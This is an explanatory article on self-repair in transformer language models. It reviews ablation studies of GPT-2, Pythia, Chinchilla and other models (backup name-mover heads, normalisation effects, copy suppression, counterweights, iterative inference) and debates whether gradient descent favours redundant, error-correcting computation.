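# Does stochastic gradient descent explain why neural networks learn redundant, self-correcting computations?

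## What redundancy and self-repair are, and the explanations in dispute

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained neural network to lose less performance than expected when someone removes one of its parts, because other parts change what they contribute. A standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Three components called name-mover heads help supply that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". Its margin, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28.

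Networks can learn self-repair without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so trains the network to work without any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, which rules dropout out as a general explanation. No layer is missing when such a model is used normally, and McGrath and colleagues remarked that the ability to work without one looks like a waste of parameters. Researchers disagree about what in ordinary training produces this ability, and about whether it needs a special explanation at all.

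### How a transformer adds up its answer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention part adds, and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part adds. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head brings in information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others. For example, a name-mover head copies "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end, where the model uses it. The MLP part processes each position separately, using many neurons.

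After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its size, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. The 2.57 in the example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Since the stream is a running sum, each logit is also a sum, as long as the divisor stays fixed. Each head and MLP layer contributes one term, which is its direct effect. A component can also affect the logits indirectly by changing the input to later layers. To measure the direct and indirect effects together, researchers ablate the component, which means they replace its output with zeros, its average, or its output on another prompt, and then run the rest of the model. The change in the final logits is the component's total effect.

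Under self-repair, the total effect of ablating a useful component is smaller than the component's direct effect, because later components change their outputs in ways that partly compensate. Otherwise, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes both the component's own contribution to the output and an input that later layers may use.

### Training and the loss landscape

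Training adjusts a model's parameters, mostly the weights in its matrices, to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative of it. At each step SGD draws a small random batch of data, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

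$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \ell_{B}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $\ell_{B}$ for the loss on batch $B$. A common picture treats the parameters as a position and the loss as the height of the ground there. SGD then descends through a loss landscape, with some jitter, because each batch gives a slightly different slope. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty that grows with the squared size of the weights and pulls towards zero any weight that does not earn its place by lowering the loss.

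Usually, many different parameter settings reach the lowest loss. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a two-layer network that has to return its input unchanged. In the one-dimensional version, each layer multiplies its input by a number, and any two numbers whose product is 1 will work, such as 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Both pairs have the same loss, but if the second number in each drifts up by 0.05, the first pair multiplies the network's input by 1.05 and the second pair by 1.5. Two solutions can therefore compute the same function but differ greatly in how much error in their parameters they tolerate. Arditi and colleagues also found that SGD settles at 1 and 1 or at −1 and −1, depending on where it starts, even though other pairs fit equally well. A learning process's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others is called its inductive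 bias.

On this view, a purely idle backup is hard to explain. If a component has no effect on the intact model's output, the loss is the same whether or not that component could take over when another fails. The loss therefore does not push SGD to build the backup or keep it, and weight decay, where it is used, gradually removes it. Anyone who holds that training produces backups has to explain what else those components do for the intact model, or what besides the loss keeps them there.

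### Three things that go by the name of self-repair

In the simplest sense, the network has spare components. More than one part can do the same job, which is redundancy proper, and one of them does little until the others are gone. Gong and colleagues call such a part a dormant backup. By their definition, removing it has little effect while the primary components are in place, but a large effect once they are missing. They also prove that in the extreme case, a perfectly dormant backup can't be distinguished from an irrelevant component by anything measured on it in the intact model, including its activity and the effect of removing it alone. Telling them apart requires removing the primary components first and then measuring again.

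In regulation, by contrast, a later component, called a counterweight, opposes a signal in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal weakens. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and that a later MLP layer always subtracts a quarter of whatever the head adds. In the intact model, the two together contribute 1.5. If the head is removed, the MLP layer subtracts nothing, so the pair contributes 0. The logit has fallen by 1.5, although the head's direct effect was 2. Someone comparing the two figures would record 0.5 of self-repair, even though the MLP layer followed the same rule before and after the removal.

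McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model. A component $x$ normally equals some input $u$, a later component computes $f(x,u)$, and the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$. They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged if an experimenter set $x$ to zero. One answer, which they call erasure, is $f = -x$. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so $y$ is always zero. The other answer is for $f$ to be 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so that the later component adds nothing in normal operation but supplies the missing value when $x$ is set to zero. An experimenter who measured only the total effect on $y$ would find zero in both cases. The MLP layer that subtracts a quarter is a partial version of erasure, and a backup head is a partial version of the second function.

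In a real model, the same ablation can cause both, along with other effects. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the total repair after damage to a set of heads into the sum of three terms: the suppression that counterweight heads release, the net change in what all the other components contribute, and a remainder due to the final normalisation. The remainder arises because removing a component changes the size of the stream, which changes the number by which the model divides everything that is left. If the stream shrinks, every surviving contribution counts for more, even if no component has responded.

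Error correction concerns small faults in a computation that is otherwise whole. The clearest definition comes from Daniel Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, a post on the forum LessWrong about idealised computers. Murfet imagines a machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its own program. The program is robust to $s$ errors at that symbol if it still gives the right output on every run with at most $s$ misreadings. One way to achieve this is to run the whole program several times and take a majority vote, which makes the computation longer. This definition involves no missing part and requires no spare. A network could therefore have a lot of error correction and no backup heads, or a backup head for one task and little tolerance of small errors elsewhere.

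### Robustness to changed weights, activations and inputs

How well a network tolerates a disturbance also depends on whether the disturbance changes the input $x$, the parameters $\theta$, or the activations. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes from $x$ and $\theta$ on the way to its output.

Ablation usually makes a large change to activations in one place, whereas changes to the weights are typically smaller and more spread out. Gupta and colleagues tested both. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, they took ten heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the text and rounded their weights to 4-bit integers, a standard compression method called quantisation. The heads stayed active but worked less well. Their direct contribution to the margin for the right name fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin itself fell by only 0.54. The researchers calibrated the rounding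 badly on purpose, so these figures show the effect of deliberate damage to the weights, not of careful compression.

Inputs can also contain errors, such as misspellings, missing words or stray text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean arithmetic sequences, then blanked out or replaced some of the numbers. The models often still produced the right continuation. Garg and Beck describe this as related to, but distinct from, the compensation that follows an internal ablation.

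An argument for one of these kinds of robustness does not establish another. Robustness to weight changes and robustness to activation changes look the most closely related, since zeroing a head's output is formally equivalent to zeroing the matrix through which the head writes to the stream. But this is a large change to the weights, and a proof that the loss stays low under small changes does not show that it stays low under large ones. Tolerance of bad input does not imply tolerance of ablation either. A model may use one particular head to guess a misspelled word from its neighbours, and lose the ability entirely when that head is removed. Gupta and colleagues did find similar compensation after ablation and after rounding in one kind of circuit, but they established this by measuring both effects, not by inferring one from the other.

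### The positions

In comments on *Daniel Tan's Shortform*, a page of short notes on LessWrong, two researchers disagreed in July and August 2024 about where self-repair comes from. Daniel Tan suggested that self-repair is a way of coping with the messiness of real data, reasoning from grokking, the sudden late onset of generalisation in some small networks. On this view, models learn self-repair because text is noisy, ambiguous and full of exceptions, and a model can predict it better by not relying on any single internal signal.

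Murfet bet on a deeper inductive bias of learning. He works on singular learning theory, which AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview with him, introduces as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep neural networks. Some months before the exchange, he had argued in *Simple versus Short* that Bayesian learning can prefer error-correcting programs to others of equal length and accuracy. Whether neural network training shares that preference is listed in the post as an open problem, with backup heads as a good candidate example. In the exchange with Tan, he called his bet intuition and said he did not know what mechanism would make self-repair develop.

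McGrath and colleagues had already suggested a possible mechanism that also places the cause in training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component as it adjusts the weights, this acts as a kind of "natural dropout". A network that can survive the loss of a layer would then have an advantage during training, even if it has none afterwards. They called this conjecture and noted another suggested explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features in its activations than the activations have dimensions.

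Tan and Murfet both treat self-repair as something that training favours. A third position holds that much of it is a by-product of ordinary computation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identify normalisation as one source. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that successive layers each move a running prediction closer to the answer. On this hypothesis, if an early layer's contribution is missing, the prediction is further from the answer and a later layer corrects it more, which produces self-repair as a side effect. They call this framework speculative.

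Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, the counterweight, which is a component that always opposes an upstream signal in fixed proportion, even in the undamaged model. When ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, and this looks like compensation. If they are right, researchers need to explain why training produces components that oppose each other, rather than why a model would learn to survive damage it never encounters.

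## What happens when parts of a language model are removed

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's total effect with its direct effect. The formula used here comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, in which Rushing and Nanda ablate one attention head at a time and follow the logit of the correct next token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

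DE is the head's direct effect, and $\Delta$ is the value after ablation minus the value before. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effect has changed by −0.5 and the logit by −0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If later components and the final normalisation had stayed the same, the logit would have fallen by 0.5 and self-repair would have been zero.

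Rushing and Nanda mostly use resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with what the same head produced on unrelated text. The replacement usually adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so the head loses roughly its whole direct effect. They also shift the logits to average zero over the vocabulary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but could be mistaken for repair.

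Self-repair can exceed the head's direct effect, in which case the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Self-repair can also be negative, which happens when removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect because later components work worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

Some heads work by passing information to later heads and add little to the logits directly. The formula can't show whether anything replaces their work, because they have almost no direct effect to lose. It also gives only a total, so it doesn't separate the effects of backup heads, counterweights and normalisation.

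### The name-mover heads

Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 small, as it completed the sentence about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the heads the model uses for this task. Some earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others, called S-inhibition heads, use that information to make the name movers attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, other heads in the last few layers contributed more to the right name. They called eight of these heads backup name movers.

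Gong and colleagues later measured how the contributions shift. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the margin between the two names.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, so the other components made up for about 2.24. The eight backup heads' combined contribution rose by 1.11. That of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.16, as their net effect changed from lowering the margin to raising it. The backup heads therefore explain only about half of the best-known case of self-repair.

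The name movers and their backups compensate for each other. Removing only the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30, about as little as removing only the three name movers. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues get by adding up the effects of removing each head alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the effect of removing them together is about equal to the sum of their separate effects. About half of the original margin remains after all eleven name movers and backups are removed.

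To check that the backups' response matters to the output, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The backups could still make their normal contribution but could not increase it. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained. This suggests that other components compensate when the backups fail to respond.

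### Whole layers of a larger model

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model on a different task. They gave their Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then added up the changes in all later layers' direct effects on the logit of the intact model's top prediction, and called this sum the compensatory effect.

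When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in their examples, a single later attention layer contributed much more and the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

They then fitted a straight line for each layer, relating the compensation on each prompt to the direct effect that the ablation removed. The slope of the line shows how much of each lost logit the later layers restore. Past layer 13 the slope was always below one, so repair was incomplete, and in the middle layers the model restored about 70% of the loss. The line fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This shows that the size of the lost direct effect predicts the size of the compensation very well at that layer, but it doesn't show that the model recovered 92% of the loss.

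The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although ablating them does a lot of damage, and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond. After ablations in early layers, attention layers supplied a considerable part of the response. But at layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLP layers acting as counterweights, and hardly any from attention layers taking over the lost work.

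### Single heads on ordinary text

Name puzzles and factual prompts are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a large change. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda instead removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text. They ran the open model Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, the text it was trained on, and removed each head in turn. They repeated the measurement on models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Because each head matters for only a few tokens, they also looked separately at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

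Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. The repair was partial on average, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed some self-repair. No attention or MLP layer comes after them, so only the final normalisation could have produced it.

Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. Removing the same head could lower the correct token's logit by far more or far less than the head's direct effect, and sometimes raised it. For one head with a substantial direct effect, they found no clear relation between the size of that effect and how far the logit fell when they removed the head. They suggest that the model may compensate almost completely for the removal of such a head. They had suspected that McGrath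 and colleagues' results were noisy because ablating whole layers was too drastic, but the noise remained when they removed single heads.

This variation makes it hard to give a general percentage. When a head's direct effect on a token is close to zero, dividing the amount of repair by that effect produces very large values that dominate the average. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues report is best read as a result for the middle layers of one model on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

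### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backup heads without knowing the right answer to the task. An analyst first names the primary heads, such as the three name movers. For every other head, the method compares the effect of removing it while the primary heads are in place with the effect of removing it after they are gone. The score is the growth in that effect:

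$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{0} - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $u$ is the head in question, $S$ is the set of primary heads, and $z_0$ is the logits of the intact model. The subscripts on the other terms show which heads are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, and averages this variance over prompts. A head that matters equally whether the primary heads are present or removed scores zero, however important it is, while a backup scores high.

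Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfectly dormant backup can escape detection in the intact model rests on a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let $b$ be the backup's activation, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when someone removes it. The right answer receives a push of size

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

With the primary heads present, $q = 1$ and the push is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Removing the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so methods that estimate importance from gradients also assign it no importance. A second head with activation 1 but no connection to the output would look identical to the backup when the two are measured one at a time in the intact model. With the primary heads gone, $q = 0$ and the push equals $b$, so removing the backup reduces the push to zero, while removing the unconnected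 head still changes nothing.

The real backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant, since they already add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. To test how well conditional co-ablation finds the eight known backups, Gong and colleagues ranked all 141 heads other than the name movers. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score about 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, which means that much of the gain comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. However, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads in the co-ablation ranking.

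Some other measurements on the intact model score much higher than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gives 0.96, but requires knowing the task. These particular backups therefore leave detectable traces in the intact model. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns perfectly dormant backups and measurements that ignore how heads relate to one another.

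Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups respond to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and changed the model's output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary heads, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups' effect grows when those particular name movers are removed, and equally severe damage elsewhere does not reproduce the pattern.

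The backups' response is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter instead of removing them, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4% at each step, reaching 15% above normal when the name movers were fully off. Randomly chosen heads barely changed.

### Where repair seems weak or absent

Rushing and Nanda remark that, anecdotally, self-repair does not seem to occur for previous-token heads or induction heads. A previous-token head attends to the previous token. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mary", the head raises the logit of "Smith". Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may rely on such heads for basic work on every prompt, but they give no measurements for this.

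Gong and colleagues tested induction heads in eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used conditional co-ablation to choose ten more heads. They then removed all fourteen and measured how much worse the model predicted repeated text. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones, from about 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

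So other heads help to predict repeated text after the main induction heads are removed. These heads may have done part of this work all along, rather than increasing their contribution to make up for the loss, because removing such heads would also cause more damage than removing random ones. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten that conditional co-ablation chose. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by a standard method applied to the intact model did 6.9 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.7 times for conditional co-ablation.

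In a separate test, Gong and colleagues removed a set of primary heads, then held each remaining head at its normal output, one at a time, and recorded how much further performance fell. The further drop measures how much repair that head did. The ranking from conditional co-ablation agreed only weakly with these measurements, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 (1 would be perfect agreement). For induction heads the correlation was 0.19, about the same as for name movers. Some heads may therefore respond when induction heads are removed, but the test does not show what share of the loss they restore, so Rushing and Nanda's remark is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

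The name task also suggests that repair is uneven. Removing GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads lowers the margin by 1.31, and removing its induction heads lowers it by 1.34. Each drop is more than four times the drop from removing the name movers. Because these earlier heads act largely through later ones, the self-repair formula cannot measure how much of their effect the model restored. The unrestored part is still much larger than for the name movers.

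Repair also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the name task. Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the margin. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest restored only about 0.12, leaving 0.38 as damage.

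Part of the difference arises because counterweights are weaker in the larger models, so the model recovers less when they ease off. Backup heads also respond less. At a deficit of about 0.8 logits, after the counterweights had eased off, other attention heads offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model but only about 9% in the largest. This decline with size was found for name retrieval and doesn't show that large models in general lack self-repair. The Chinchilla model that restored about 70% on factual prompts has 7 billion parameters, though McGrath and colleagues used a different task and ablated whole layers.

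### What an explanation has to account for

On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name-mover heads copy names even with the primary heads in place. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the primary name movers read, skipping the layers in between, the backups also began copying names. The backups' existence is therefore less puzzling, since training tends to preserve a skill that lowers the loss on other text. It is still unclear why several heads learn the same skill, and why later heads copy less when earlier ones have already copied the name.

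An explanation must also cover the opposition already present in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups reduce the margin by 0.77 before anything is removed, and Ahmad and colleagues classify seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task as counterweights. But weaker opposition explains only part of the repair. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-retrieving heads from the larger GPT-2 XL, the remaining components restored 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from outside the counterweight group. A theory that predicts only backups or only counterweights would leave much of the measured repair unexplained.

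Larger Pythia models repair less of the loss than smaller ones, and two simple explanations cannot account for this by themselves. The first is the messiness of the training text, but all the models learned from the same text in the same order. The second is spare capacity, but larger models have more room for duplicate heads, so they should repair more. Either explanation could still be right if combined with an account of how a model's size changes what it does with the same data or the extra room.

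The known backup heads respond to the loss of particular heads, and repair on ordinary text varies from token to token. Anyone making a general argument that training favours error-tolerant solutions would have to explain why the name mover heads have substitutes while the heads that guide them apparently have much less protection.

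## Whether self-repair is a response to damage or a by-product of normal computation

Ablating a component changes its output but not the model's weights. Later components still apply the same rules to their inputs, so their weights already determine how they respond to the damage. The dispute is about what those rules do in the intact model. A component that did nothing useful until another one failed would suggest that training favours tolerance of damage. If the rules already lower the loss in the intact model, or simply follow from the architecture, self-repair is a by-product of normal computation and gives much weaker evidence about what training favours.

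### Normalisation

The clearest by-product comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda work out what happens when they ablate a head in the last layer, where no other component can respond:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

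$S'$ is the divisor after the ablation. If it equals $S$, the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly the head's direct effect. But a head that strongly predicts the next token often writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing it shortens the stream. This makes $S'$ smaller than $S$, and the first term then amplifies the logit.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head adds 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 is self-repair, although no other component has changed its output. If the head had added only 0.1, removing it would have raised the logit by about 0.1.

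This kind of repair multiplies all the surviving logits by the same factor. It makes the model more confident in the token that the remaining components rank highest, but it restores no information and can't change the order of the tokens. If the right token ranked first only because of the missing head, the repair makes the model more confident in a wrong one.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation (replacing the head's output with its average), and 100% after zero ablation (replacing it with zeros). For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping.

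To estimate how much this matters in general, they summed the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. In many layers, across several models, that remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. They warn against reading this as a precise figure. The share for a single token can be extreme, so they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging. The 30% average could therefore partly reflect a minority of tokens where normalisation outweighs the head's whole direct effect.

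In places, Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head adds 1 logit, and the model restores 0.6 logits after its removal, 0.3 of them through normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair. It is safer to read the 30% as a share of the direct effect, because their calculation divides by the direct effect.

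They initially assumed that models repair themselves intentionally, but this result made them more cautious. An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and some of the resulting behavior may be an uninteresting side effect. They suggest either freezing the divisor during ablation or avoiding zero ablation. They also say their results do not show that all self-repair is a by-product.

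### Anti-erasure

Other self-repair occurs when a later component counteracts an earlier one and stops doing so once the earlier one is removed. If an early component adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and an experimenter records $0.7x$ of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires a causal link between the two components. If a third component drove both of them, ablating the first would leave the subtraction in place, and there would be no self-repair.

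McGrath and colleagues had seen whole MLP layers behave this way, and Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed a late attention head and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the MLP layer as a whole was nearly always raising the correct token's logit, but the neuron that repaired the most had usually been lowering it, and lowered it less after the ablation.

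These figures come from choosing the strongest neuron on each token after seeing the results. Thousands of other neurons also shift slightly, some in the opposite direction, so the combined response of the top few can exceed that of the whole layer. The strongest neurons also vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a few anti-erasing neurons account for much of the repair but are only part of what happens in an MLP layer after an ablation.

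### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that an attention head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (head 10.7), can improve the model's predictions by opposing those made in earlier layers. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

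The head's weights are well suited to this. McDougall and colleagues calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token, and for about 96% of the vocabulary it was that same token. For about 85% of the vocabulary, the token the head attends to is also among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When they removed everything except this behaviour and ran the model on ordinary web text, the head kept 76.9% of its original effect on the model's predictions.

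On that text, removing head 10.7 raises the loss. The head therefore helps the intact model by correcting overconfident copying, and self-repair follows from the same behaviour. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the score for "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. When the name movers are removed, the head has much less to suppress.

McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the margin before and after they removed the three name movers. Head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the total increase. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which do not strongly oppose the right name in the intact model but begin to support it after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads work by a qualitatively different mechanism. So copy suppression explains a large part of the repair on this task, but the backup heads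 still need an explanation.

### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis could explain self-repair as a by-product of normal computation. On this view, each layer removes part of the remaining error in the running prediction. Suppose the right value for a logit is 8, the prediction starts at 0, and each of three layers adds half of what is missing. The layers add 4, 2 and 1, and the model ends at 7. If an experimenter removes the first layer's contribution, the other two add 4 and 2, and the model ends at 6. The first layer's direct effect was 4, but removing it lowers the result by only 1. The later layers make up the other 3 by following the same rule they follow when nothing has been removed.

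The name task would work similarly. An early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and perhaps also writes a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is missing, the original signal remains in the stream, and the next capable head copies the name instead. This fits the earlier findings that backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, and that they start copying when they receive the stream from before the name movers.

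Rushing and Nanda looked for the "job done" signal by adding a head's output to its own input and running the model again. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less the more of its own output they added, as one would expect from a head that stops when its task is complete. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two. A head that adds more when its contribution is already present isn't reducing a remaining error, so this test supports the hypothesis for some heads but counts against it as a general account of how layers work.

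More general evidence is also mixed. Language models build up their predictions gradually over many layers and can still be fairly accurate without the last layer, which fits the hypothesis. But Rushing and Nanda point to circuits in which specialised heads depend on each other, such as the S-inhibition heads that guide the name movers. They suggest that some steps may be too complex or resource-intensive for several layers to perform. Iterative inference is therefore most plausible for simple tasks that many heads can do, such as copying a name.

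### Varying the size of the disturbance

Most ablation experiments compare a component at full strength with the same component removed. These two measurements can't show whether a later component switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the disturbance in small steps.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

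Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. An activation of 4, the midpoint, favours neither verdict. Ahmad and colleagues place any value of the neuron on a scale, which they call the dose axis:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own, which is −4 in this case. The neuron keeps its normal value of 6 at $\lambda = 1$, moves to the midpoint at $\lambda = 0$, and takes the partner's value of 2 at $\lambda = -1$.

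Every ordinary ablation falls on this axis, often in an unexpected place. Setting the example neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which is further towards "false" than the false statement would push it, so an experimenter who meant to remove the neuron's vote would instead reverse and double it. Replacing the neuron with its average gives a dose near zero over many statements, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for some pairs in the study. Resampling from other statements of the same kind can leave the vote unchanged or reverse it, depending on the statement drawn.

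Ahmad and colleagues think these uncontrolled doses account for much of the apparent noise in self-repair. That is plausible for their own task, but they did not study ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

### The affine law

To see how other parts of the model respond, Ahmad and colleagues measured individual directions, which are units such as a single neuron or one output channel of a head. For each direction $r$, they set the core to a given dose and then replaced $r$'s activation with the value it takes on the partner statement under the matching dose. The resulting drop in the margin for the right verdict is $r$'s contribution, $E_r$. A negative contribution means that $r$ was working against the right verdict. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

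$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is $r$'s contribution when the core favours neither verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how $r$'s contribution changes with the core's signal. If the slope is negative, $r$ is a counterweight, because the part of its contribution that depends on the core opposes the core, and if it is positive, $r$ is a relay that passes the core's signal on.

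One neuron in Qwen's last layer contributes −1.79 on its own and has a slope of −1.16. The line therefore predicts a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core at the midpoint and −0.63 with the core fully reversed. The measured values are about −2.87 for the intact model and −0.50 for the full reversal. Neutralising the core therefore reduces the neuron's opposition by more than one logit, which a conventional ablation study would record as self-repair.

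Of 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and these comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median prediction error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama).

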